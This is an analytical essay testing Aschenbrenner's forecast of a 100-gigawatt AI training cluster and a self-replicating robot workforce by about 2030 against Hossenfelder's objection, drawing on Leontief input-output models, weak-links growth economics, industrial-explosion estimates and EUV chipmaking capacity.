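# Could a 100-gigawatt AI cluster and a large robot workforce be built within a few years?

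## The claim, the objection and the units

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, which are buildings that hold specialised chips, the networks that join them, and electrical and cooling equipment. A cluster is a set of these chips linked closely enough to work on one computing job. Clusters and their electricity use have grown quickly this decade, so a forecast about AI is now also a forecast about power plants, chip factories and construction.

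On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, released a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. Its main subject, as Kannegieter noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), is the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. The essay also claims that a single training cluster would draw 100 gigawatts (GW) of electricity by about 2030, roughly the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors, and that once AI had far outstripped human researchers, robot factories would build more robot factories. On 20 June the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied that either project would mean changing the entire world economy, and that this cannot happen in a few years.

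### Aschenbrenner's projection

The cluster figures come from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* in which Aschenbrenner extends one trend to the end of the decade. He calls them back-of-the-envelope calculations, and every entry below is approximate.

| Year | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | Aschenbrenner's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
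| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | more than 20% of US electricity production |

The starting point is the cluster on which OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Outside estimates put it at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nvidia's later H100 does two to three times the work of an A100, so Aschenbrenner counts the cluster as 10,000 H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one.

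From there Aschenbrenner applies a growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2 each year, or ten every two years. Over eight years that gives a factor of 10,000, which turns 10,000 chips into 100 million. Growth since he wrote fits this rate well. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. But that record is short and ends near the 1 GW row, with the two larger steps still to come.

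An H100 draws 700 watts. Situational Awareness cites an estimate that cooling, networking and storage bring the total to about 1,400 watts. Aschenbrenner assumes some gain in efficiency and uses 1 kilowatt (kW) per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100 million H100-equivalents draw 100 million kW, or 100 GW.

Aschenbrenner assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every row of his table, so power grows exactly as fast as computing. That is a strong assumption, because chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year for leading AI chips and 26% for a broader set. Over eight years, those rates would cut the power needed for 100 million H100-equivalents to about 7 to 16 GW. Aschenbrenner answers that a breakthrough in efficiency would lead to more computing, not lower power use. On that reading, he is mainly projecting the amount of electricity, and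 the chip count in the last row is less certain. So far, the one-kilowatt figure has been roughly right. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in Epoch AI's data of late November 2026, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. That is 0.84 kW each, or a little over 1 kW including cooling and other overhead.

Aschenbrenner thinks AGI would probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, so he does not treat the 2030 cluster as a condition for it. He says that power is the most likely constraint on supply and that natural gas is the way around it.

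The claim about robots, made in Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, depends by contrast on AI first becoming vastly better than people at research. Such AI would "solve robotics", which Aschenbrenner regards as mainly a software problem, with the hardware well on its way. In factories, AI would first take over from human managers and direct human workers, and robots would later replace those workers. He argues that labour now stops factories from building more factories without limit, because with a fixed number of workers each further machine adds less output. Robots that did all the work would remove that limit, and factories could then multiply until, in his image, they covered the Nevada desert. He thinks the economy could then grow by 30% a year or more, and quite possibly double several times in a year.

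He gives no number of robots and no firm date. In the chapter, superintelligence arrives by the end of the decade and the industrial consequences follow over the 2030s. He also allows a few years of delay to solve the software, run tests in the physical world, and produce enough robots by ordinary means before robots can do the building themselves. Regulation and public resistance could add to the delay.

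### Hossenfelder's objection

Hossenfelder's reply, Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), concedes a good deal. She agrees that AI will outsmart people before long and that it will then improve its own algorithms. She parts from Aschenbrenner over how fast the physical world can follow. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can raise the output of one high-end product without raising the output of every component that goes into it.
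2. More components mean physical changes: materials to move, plans to approve, and people who have to do things.
3. Whatever people must do is very slow.
4. So neither a 100-gigawatt cluster nor a large robot workforce can exist within six years, and the robots will take "decades at best".

Her example for step 3 is the European physics laboratory CERN, which took years just to plan its next collider. She also argues that building the robots leads to a regress. Their factories need raw materials, and if robots are to mine and carry those materials, those robots must also come from factories that need raw materials.

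The regress is a problem of how to start. People can mine the ore and assemble the first robots, as they do now, and robots could then take over more of the work. Aschenbrenner includes this stage and gives it a few years at most, while Hossenfelder thinks the whole process takes decades. Neither estimates how many robots the first stage must produce or how fast existing factories could make them.

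Steps 1 and 2 describe what has to happen and are hard to dispute in outline, but they don't establish how long it would take. The conclusion "not within six years" also requires that at least one necessary component, shipment or approval will take longer than that to arrive in the needed quantity, even if buyers start at once and pay whatever it costs. Hossenfelder offers the CERN case but no figures for chips, turbines or transformers. Step 1 also needs a qualification, because a cluster that takes a small share of an industry's output can grow by taking a larger share, without the industry growing. Situational Awareness makes this point about chips, noting that AI processors used less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2024. The same chapter also says this spare capacity would run out, since total AI demand in 2030 would be several times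 TSMC's capacity at the time.

Hossenfelder closes with three failed forecasts. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would do any human work within 20 years, Marvin Minsky said in the 1970s that human-level machines were a few years away, and Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the technological singularity would come within 30 years. These forecasts are weaker support than the steps above because they were wrong about when machines would become intelligent, and Hossenfelder largely accepts that part of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

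Aschenbrenner and Hossenfelder agree more about the causes of delay than their tone suggests. Aschenbrenner also says that chips take perhaps a year to arrive, while power, land, permits and construction take much longer. He complains that environmental review and utility regulation stretch projects of a few years into a decade or more. But he calls these barriers "entirely self-made" and thinks a determined government could clear them, whereas Hossenfelder treats slowness as a human trait. Much of the disagreement over the cluster therefore depends on how much of the delay is legal and how much is physical, since changing the law would not eliminate the time needed to build new factories.

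### Power, energy and the size of 100 gigawatts

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is supplied or used. It equals 1,000 megawatts (MW), or a million kilowatts (kW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so one kilowatt for one hour is a kilowatt-hour. A billion kilowatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a cluster that drew 100 GW continuously would use 876 TWh in a year.

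American power plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, so the cluster would use about a fifth of that amount. All data centres worldwide, including those not used for AI, used 485 TWh in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Aschenbrenner's cluster alone would need over nine-tenths of that 2030 total.

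A 100 GW cluster would use a smaller share of U.S. capacity, which is the most that power plants can supply at one moment. The U.S. Energy Information Administration counted 1,281 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and 100 GW is about 8% of that. The two percentages differ because power plants stand idle or run below their limit much of the time. Together, American plants produced about 40% of what they would have produced at full output all year. Comparing a cluster's constant draw with total capacity therefore makes the cluster look less than half as large as it is.

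Epoch AI estimates that data centres also consume only 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At those rates, a 100 GW cluster would use 526–701 TWh a year, or 12–16% of American generation. The grid or on-site plant must still be able to meet peak demand.

Estimates of a data centre's size often give its IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. The whole site draws more, chiefly for cooling. The ratio of site power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At a PUE of 1.3, a 100 GW site has about 77 GW for its computers, and 100 GW of computers needs a 130 GW site. Aschenbrenner's figure of one kilowatt per chip includes an allowance for cooling,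 so his 100 GW is the power of the whole site.

### What a data centre needs before it can run

A developer first needs land and permits to build on it. The next inputs are the building, the electrical equipment that takes in high-voltage power and delivers it to the servers, and the chillers or cooling towers that remove the heat. To supply the electricity, either a grid operator agrees to connect the site or the developer builds generation beside it. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that slow grid connections are pushing many developers, mostly in the United States, towards building their own gas plants. The last inputs are the chips and the networking that lets them work as one machine. Nearly every stage requires construction workers and electricians. Economists call such inputs complements because they are useful only together. A hall full of processors can't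 compute anything without a transformer, and extra processors can't replace one. Some of the work can go on in parallel, so the time to completion depends on the bottleneck, the input that arrives last. An input's lead time is the time from ordering it, or applying for it in the case of a permit, to having it.

### One cluster or the whole fleet, by 2030 or later

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW figure is for a single cluster. Situational Awareness has a separate table for the AI fleet, which is all the AI data centres in a country or the world, whoever owns them. In that table, the power used for AI rises from the equivalent of 1–2% of US electricity production in 2024 to 100% in 2030, or about 485 GW on average, though not all of it would be used in the United States. A world fleet of 100 GW in 2030 would therefore be roughly a fifth of the size he projects, and it might not include a 100 GW cluster.

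A forecast of 100 GW of total AI capacity does not imply a single 100 GW cluster. In a white paper with the electricity research organisation EPRI, Epoch AI expects the largest individual training runs to draw 4–16 GW in 2030, but finds it plausible that AI capacity will exceed 100 GW worldwide by that year, with over 50 GW of it in the United States. To estimate the power for a single run, Epoch AI starts with computing growth of 4–5 times a year, which is faster than Aschenbrenner's rate. It then divides by the gain in efficiency and by the growth in the length of training runs, since a longer run needs less power for the same work. This gives power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. Epoch AI did not model in detail whether suppliers could deliver that much, and does not claim to be certain that they could.

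A 100 GW cluster could be spread across many sites. Hossenfelder pictures a compact machine, because distance means moving more data around. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner calls whether the cluster can be spread out a key uncertainty, and says that power would be much easier to find for 100 locations. Each would need 1 GW, about the size of the largest sites running in late 2026, but all 100 would have to work on the same job. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI, though at a far smaller scale. Operators can also divide one large data centre among many users and tasks, so its size is only an upper limit on the size of the cluster inside it.

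In Aschenbrenner's table, "by 2030" means eight years after GPT-4 finished training, or about August 2030. Hossenfelder's "within six years" runs to June 2030, so they are arguing over nearly the same deadline for the cluster. She applies the six-year deadline to robots too, but his own account puts most of the industrial expansion in the 2030s. She says that robots will come, but much later.

If power use doesn't reach 100 GW by 2030, it could do so soon after. If the largest training runs reached 4–16 GW that year and kept growing at 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, they would pass 100 GW between about 2032 and 2034. These dates only extrapolate a trend, and Epoch AI regards growth beyond 2030 as the most uncertain part of its forecast, since a single model would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need more power than the largest existing power stations supply.

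## What economic theory says about scaling up one product

In the standard economic model of a product that needs all its components, a missing component stops production, which supports part of Hossenfelder's argument in Nautilus. But in the same model, a product can grow tenfold while many of its suppliers barely expand. The model also contains no delays, so her six-year limit needs a separate argument about time.

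### Fixed proportions

Fixed-proportions production is the strictest case of complements: each unit of output needs a set amount of every input. If a unit takes a1 of the first input, a2 of the second and so on, and a producer has x1, x2, ..., xn of them, then

output = min(x1/a1, x2/a2, ..., xn/an)

Each ratio is the number of units that one input would allow if the others were unlimited, and output equals the smallest ratio. Economists also call this Leontief production, after Wassily Leontief.

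Suppose, with invented figures, that a 100 MW data centre requires 100,000 chips, two large transformers and 500 worker-years of construction. A developer has a million chips, 12 transformers and 4,000 worker-years. The developer has enough chips for ten data centres and enough workers for eight, but can build only six because there are only enough transformers for six. Another million chips would not increase that number. Four more transformers would raise it to eight, and after that the developer would need more workers as well.

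### Suppliers of suppliers

Components have components of their own. Leontief's method for following them, input-output analysis, starts from a table A that lists how much each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of its output. If d is the list of finished goods that buyers want, total output x must cover those goods plus everything that industries use up in making them, so x = Ax + d. Solving for x gives

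x = (I − A)⁻¹ d

where I is the matrix equivalent of the number one. The term (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. It converts a list of finished goods into the full amount that each industry must produce, including supplies for its suppliers, supplies for their suppliers, and so on.

In a hypothetical economy with two industries, making a dollar of electricity requires 10 cents of steel, and making a dollar of steel requires 20 cents of electricity. If buyers want another $100 of electricity, power companies need $10 of steel, steelmakers need $2 of electricity to make it, and that electricity requires another 20 cents of steel. Each round is much smaller than the last, so in total, output must rise by about $102.04 of electricity and $10.20 of steel.

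Hossenfelder's regress, in which robots need mines and the mines need robots, has the same structure. The chain of requirements never ends, but the total is finite in any economy that produces more than it uses up, so the regress alone doesn't make a robot workforce impossible. However, the Leontief inverse, which gives this total, doesn't show whether steelmakers have spare furnaces or how long new ones would take to build.

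### How much each supplier must grow

How far a cluster can grow by taking a larger share of a supplier's output depends on how much of that output AI already buys. The calculation below is simple arithmetic, not a result from a published model. Set the supplier's present output at 1, and let AI buy a share s of it while other customers buy 1 − s. If AI's purchases grow k-fold and the others stay constant, the supplier must produce ks + (1 − s), which is the same as

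1 + s(k − 1)

| AI's share today | Supplier's output for 10 times the AI purchases | Supplier's output for 100 times | Most that AI purchases can grow if supply stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.18 times today's | 2.98 times | 50-fold |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 10.9 times | 10-fold |
| 30% | 3.7 times | 30.7 times | 3.3-fold |
| 60% | 6.4 times | 60.4 times | 1.7-fold |

The last column is 1/s, the factor by which AI purchases could grow if they took up the supplier's whole current output. A mixture of expansion and displacement is more likely. Suppose AI purchases start at 10% of a supplier's output, the supplier expands by half, and its other customers halve their purchases. Those customers then take 0.45 of the original output, which leaves 1.05 for AI, or 10.5 times the initial amount.

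Buying only a small share of a supplier's output gives AI room to grow only once. If AI starts with a 2% share and its purchases grow tenfold while other customers' stay the same, the supplier's output must rise by 18%, and AI's share reaches 17%. Another tenfold increase would require the supplier to expand to 2.5 times its new size. A forecast that extends a trend through several tenfold steps, as Aschenbrenner's does, can therefore be easy to meet at first and hard to meet later, even if the trend itself doesn't change.

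AI's share of suppliers' output also differs along the supply chain. Makers of structural steel and concrete sell to the whole construction industry, so AI's share of their output is probably small, even counting the steel inside turbines and transformers, which the Leontief inverse would include. A firm that makes a part only for AI processors has no other customers whose supply it could divert to AI, so it must grow as fast as AI does. Hossenfelder's phrase "changing the entire world economy" is therefore too broad for a single cluster, which depends far more on a few specialised suppliers.

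### Steps in series and in parallel

The chain of dependent steps that takes the longest in total sets a project's finishing date, and planners call it the critical path. In a hypothetical data centre project, permits take 9 months and construction then takes 12. The developer orders transformers and chips on the first day, and the transformers arrive after 24 months and the chips after 12. Installation and testing take 6 months and can't begin until everything else is ready.

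| What the developer pays extra for | Permits, then building | Transformers | Chips | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 + 12 = 21 months | 24 | 12 | 6 | 30 months |
| Faster building | 9 + 6 = 15 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| Earlier transformers | 9 + 12 = 21 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| Both | 9 + 6 = 15 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 21 |

Faster building alone saves no time, because the site would still wait for its transformers. The two payments together save nine months, after which permits and building again determine when the site is ready. Money can buy extra crews and night shifts, but it generally can't shorten a legally fixed consultation period or make concrete cure much faster.

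In the example, the developer gets transformers early by paying another customer for a place in the queue. This speeds up one project but delays someone else's. If every AI developer tries it, prices rise, but the number of transformers stays the same until manufacturers add capacity, and they have to build a factory before they can make the extra transformers. One rich company can therefore build much faster than usual even when the industry as a whole cannot.

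A long lead time doesn't permanently limit growth either. If a mine takes three years to open and a buyer wants output to double every year, capacity has to be eight times larger after three years. Mining companies could meet that demand by having seven times their existing capacity under construction, though this would be expensive and they would have to believe the forecast. But for a 2030 deadline, the delay matters most, because anything with a four-year lead time has to be on order in 2026.

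### Substitution and prices

Economists measure how easily producers can substitute one input for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. Fixed proportions are the extreme case of σ = 0, where price changes don't affect the ratio. At σ = 0.3, a 10% rise in the price of copper relative to aluminium would lower the ratio of copper to aluminium by about 3%.

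Aluminium, for example, can replace copper in the windings of motors and transformers. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays by Damon Binder, puts the aluminium versions at about 1.3 times the size and weight of copper ones for the same output, which would be acceptable for most industrial uses. One reader agreed that they would be larger but doubted that they would be heavier. This substitution relieves a shortage of copper but not a shortage of transformer factories, because a factory still has to make the transformer.

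A higher price for a scarce input makes some other customers buy less, which frees supply for AI without any new factory. It also gives manufacturers a reason to run more shifts and, in time, to build new plants and redesign products. Some of these responses take years, so σ is usually lower over one year than over ten. A shortage that would stop a project due next spring may only raise the cost of one due in 2032.

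### Weak links

Growth economists apply the same reasoning to the economy as a whole. They treat production as a set of tasks that must all be done, and call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the examples of the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, supply chains during Covid-19, and the ASML machines that print computer chips. He adds that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, which gives firms a reason to expand them.

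Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the output Yi of each task into total output Y with the formula

Y = (Σ Yi^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With two tasks and σ = 0.5, this becomes 1/(1/Y1 + 1/Y2). If each task has an output of 1, the total is 0.5. Raising the first task's output to 10 increases the total to only 0.91, and as it grows without limit, the total approaches 1, the output of the second task. At any σ below one, a fixed output in one task limits the total, however much the others produce.

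They choose σ = 0.3. Published estimates of substitution between capital and labour run from about 0.3 to 0.7, and in their model σ for separate tasks must be lower than the value for capital and labour. They also note that the share of American business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Falling prices outweighed rising quantities, as one would expect if computing can't easily replace other inputs.

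Jones and Tonetti then ask how much output would rise if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share c of costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by just under 1% at σ = 0.3 and by 2% at σ = 0.5. Infinitely productive cognitive labour, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3. The draft of Jones's article gives 18%, but Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, gives 19%.

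These results are so small partly because every worker stays in the same task. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating 95% of tasks, which multiplies output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Suppose people had previously done all the work, with equal numbers on each task. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining 5%, those tasks would have 20 times as many workers and output would rise about 72-fold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same kind of formula and similarly concludes that the one-off gains can be very large even when tasks are strong complements. The gains therefore depend heavily on how many tasks remain and whether people can retrain for them.

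Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future in a model where automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the 2040 growth figure for this faster case to 13%.

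The historical estimates behind these simulations are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. In their main estimate, machines' productivity has improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true rate of automation was half the ChatGPT estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They also label the paper preliminary.

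Even a correct forecast of slow economic growth would be little evidence of how fast one cluster could be built. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity in the American computer industry grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, while the business sector as a whole averaged 1.2% over 1950–2023. Output of a single product can grow faster still by taking inputs from others. Their model also assumes that firms can move capital between tasks immediately, without waiting for equipment. So although it supports Hossenfelder's view that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else, it can't show that a cluster would take more than six years.

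### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts from the opposite case, in which people are no longer needed for any task. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents it as a rough research note. Davidson and Hadshar divide the expansion into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through cameras and giving each one advice. The estimate is that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Multiplying these figures and rounding gives about ten times today's physical output. This leaves out a weak link, because better workers can't get ten times as much from machines that already run near their limit. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining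 Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of dependent steps and finds that the gains from automation depend on how many steps are suited to AI and on whether those steps are next to each other.

Robots replace human workers in the second stage. A set of factories could make robot parts, the machines that make those parts, and more robots to run the machines, though a single robot probably couldn't copy itself. Each round would increase the capacity for the next, so the number of robots would grow exponentially. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines would build things faster than large ones can. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit fly populations can double within days and rat populations in about six weeks, and they think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks.

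They use two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots could double at the start of the second stage, assuming present-day machines and abundant AI to control them.

- American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints billions, but only the ratio matters.) If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, giving a year or less.
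- A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories, and the extra cost of building them quickly, lengthen this to one or two years, and cheaper cognitive labour brings it back to about a year.

The first method leaves out wear on the machines, which would lengthen the doubling time, and the output of machines added along the way, which would shorten it. It also counts only manufacturers' capital, although manufacturers depend on mines and power plants. The second assumes that a robot can already do everything a person can. Davidson and Hadshar's summary estimate is "on the order of a year" in the main text but a few years in the appendix. The number of robots in the world most recently took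 six years to double.

They expect growth to speed up as experience makes robots cheaper to produce, and they think the growth rate would double after one to five doublings. The total time depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, their figure for the whole economy. A 64-fold increase then takes 4.5 years if the first doubling takes one year, 13.5 years if it takes three, and 27 years if it takes six. This range covers most of the gap between Aschenbrenner's timeline of a few years and Hossenfelder's of decades.

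Davidson and Hadshar also agree with Hossenfelder that physical change will lag behind software. Office work and AI research leave plenty of records that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. They think robots become twice as cost-effective every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system immediately, but it would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

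In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates the doubling time from the whole supply chain. In the first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he combines input-output tables for 398 American industries with data on the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. From these he calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. He finds that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. In the third part, he allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and makes other changes in method, and arrives at a doubling time of four to eight months.

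Binder's calculation addresses Hossenfelder's point about components more directly than Forethought's does, because it makes every supplier grow together. It is still an upper limit, because the first part, also posted as *AI Industrial Takeoff*, gives the growth rate after production has concentrated in the industries that matter most for it, and today's economy first has to reach that state. An economy that reinvested everything would also leave nothing for people to consume.

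### Objections to both models

Some critics think the weak-links forecasts are too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as people by about 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for an outcome like this, since growth explodes when machines take over the last tasks, but they expect it to happen later. They think people will keep some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, and data centres also depend on electricians.

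The evidence for robots by 2030 is thin. Bayesian Investor relies partly on measurements by METR, a research organisation, that show AI completing increasingly long tasks. It assumes that this trend will extend from cognitive to physical work, but Forethought gives several reasons to expect physical work to lag. Bayesian Investor replies that the remaining work on robots is mostly ordinary hardware engineering, and accepts that energy will limit growth even once labour no longer does.

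Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas. In their model an idea raises productivity across all tasks, whereas real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also does not separately include AI that improves AI, or digital workers whose numbers could grow quickly. Research aimed at a bottleneck should help when the obstacle is a poor design, but it is less useful when the obstacle is a queue at a permitting office. Coey concedes that suggesting these additions is much easier than building a model with them.

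Forethought's estimate faces the opposite criticism, because it leaves out limits on materials and some equipment. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not raw materials, to set the final limit on the number of robots. They accept that factories or infrastructure could hold back the whole expansion if they get cheaper more slowly than robots do. This might happen in energy production, which Binder finds is the tightest bottleneck with current technology in the fourth part of his series. Readers of the first part argued about whether oil supplies could support an economy ten times larger. One suggested making oil from coal or natural gas, which companies already do, although production would have to increase greatly.

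People may also choose to go slowly. Conversable Economist counts organisational and political change among the possible weak links, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that human decisions could delay or stop the expansion. But a government could speed up permits as well as withhold them, so this objection alone does not favour decades over years.

Nanotechnology is the least certain part of Forethought's model. Davidson and Hadshar mention that AI could skip much of the slow growth in robot factories if it developed nanotechnology early. But Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Without an estimate of that difficulty, nobody can usefully predict when nanotechnology might be developed.

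### Which quantities decide the matter

For robots, the most important unknown is when machines will be able to do nearly all the physical work of making more machines. Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast holds while people remain essential to a few tasks, and Forethought's calculation applies only after that. The outcome then depends on how many robots already exist and how long the first doubling takes. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, while at the recent pace it would take six years to double once.

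Even on Bayesian Investor's forecast, general-purpose robots would arrive around the 2030 deadline, too late to build the factories and power plants that the cluster needs. Human workers would have to do most of that work, perhaps with better planning by AI. The growth models therefore matter less for the cluster than the share of each essential supplier's output that goes to AI, how fast that supplier can expand, and how much extra spending can shorten the critical path. AI's share is especially high at the companies that make advanced chips and the memory they use.

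## Chips: how many gigawatts can the factories supply?

A few companies make nearly all the world's advanced processors and the memory that goes with them. By counting these companies' chipmaking machines, we can estimate how many gigawatts of data centres their output could fill.

### From lithography machine to server rack

A processor begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. In a factory called a fab, machines add and remove material in thousands of steps until the wafer holds dozens of processors. Lithography sets the pattern for each layer. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography tool projects an image onto it through a mask, which works like a stencil. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells tools that produce it. TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which most new AI chips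 of 2026 use, has about 70 lithography layers, about 20 of them EUV.

Memory makers use the same tools to make DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. For AI, they stack DRAM chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then joins the HBM stacks to the processor, usually with a TSMC method called CoWoS. Assemblers build these packages into servers and racks. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 processors.

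HBM and this kind of packaging are used almost entirely for AI. Wafers and EUV tools are also used for phone and PC chips, but AI is taking over the newest production lines. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI uses just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. At a 60% share, AI purchases can grow only 1.7-fold, by displacing all other buyers, before TSMC has to expand.

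### The EUV calculation

Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, estimates the most that EUV tools would allow by 2030. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip and data-centre supply chain. The estimate has five steps:

1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers.
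2. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. An EUV tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips a year therefore occupies 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
4. Fabs already have 250 to 300 EUV tools. ASML makes about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030, so there will be about 700 by the end of the decade.
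5. If all 700 worked for AI, they could supply chips for 200 GW of new data centres a year.

The arithmetic is sound. Step 2 leaves roughly 900,000 passes for the 5-nanometre and memory wafers, or about five per memory wafer. This fits Patel's remark that EUV makes up a much smaller share of the cost of DRAM than of processors. In step 4, a steady rise from 70 to 100 tools a year adds about 425 over five years, for a total of 675 to 725.

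The wafer count is harder to check, because it comes from SemiAnalysis' own data. Situational Awareness offers a rough comparison. It assumes 35 H100s per wafer and one kilowatt per H100, so a gigawatt would take about 29,000 wafers. That is half Patel's figure, but it covers only the GPUs, while a Rubin system also has CPUs and networking chips.

Patel's 200 GW is for one year's output of new chips, whereas Aschenbrenner's 100 GW is the size of one cluster, which could contain chips made over several years. Patel also counts only the power that the servers draw, and the sites would need 20–30% more.

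### How the ceiling moves

The ceiling is the number of tools times AI's share of their time, divided by the tools needed per gigawatt. Each row below changes only one of Patel's assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Ceiling, GW a year |
|---|---|
| None: 700 tools, all for AI | 200 |
| AI gets half of the tools' time | 100 |
| AI gets 30% | 60 |
| Tools shipped during 2030 are not yet running (600 tools) | 171 |
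| ASML expands faster (860 tools) | 246 |
| Each tool averages 150 wafers an hour | 400 |
| A fifth fewer working chips from every wafer | 160 |
| Chips draw a quarter less power from the same silicon | 150 |

Of the changes that would lower the estimate, AI's share of EUV capacity matters most. Patel's 200 GW figure assumes that AI gets every tool, which Patel accepts won't happen. The energy-data company Enverus expects AI to use only about 30% of the world's EUV passes by 2030, up from 20–25% in 2025. Its central estimate is 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. At a 30% share, Patel's figures would give 60 GW, so Enverus must also assume fewer tools or more passes per gigawatt.

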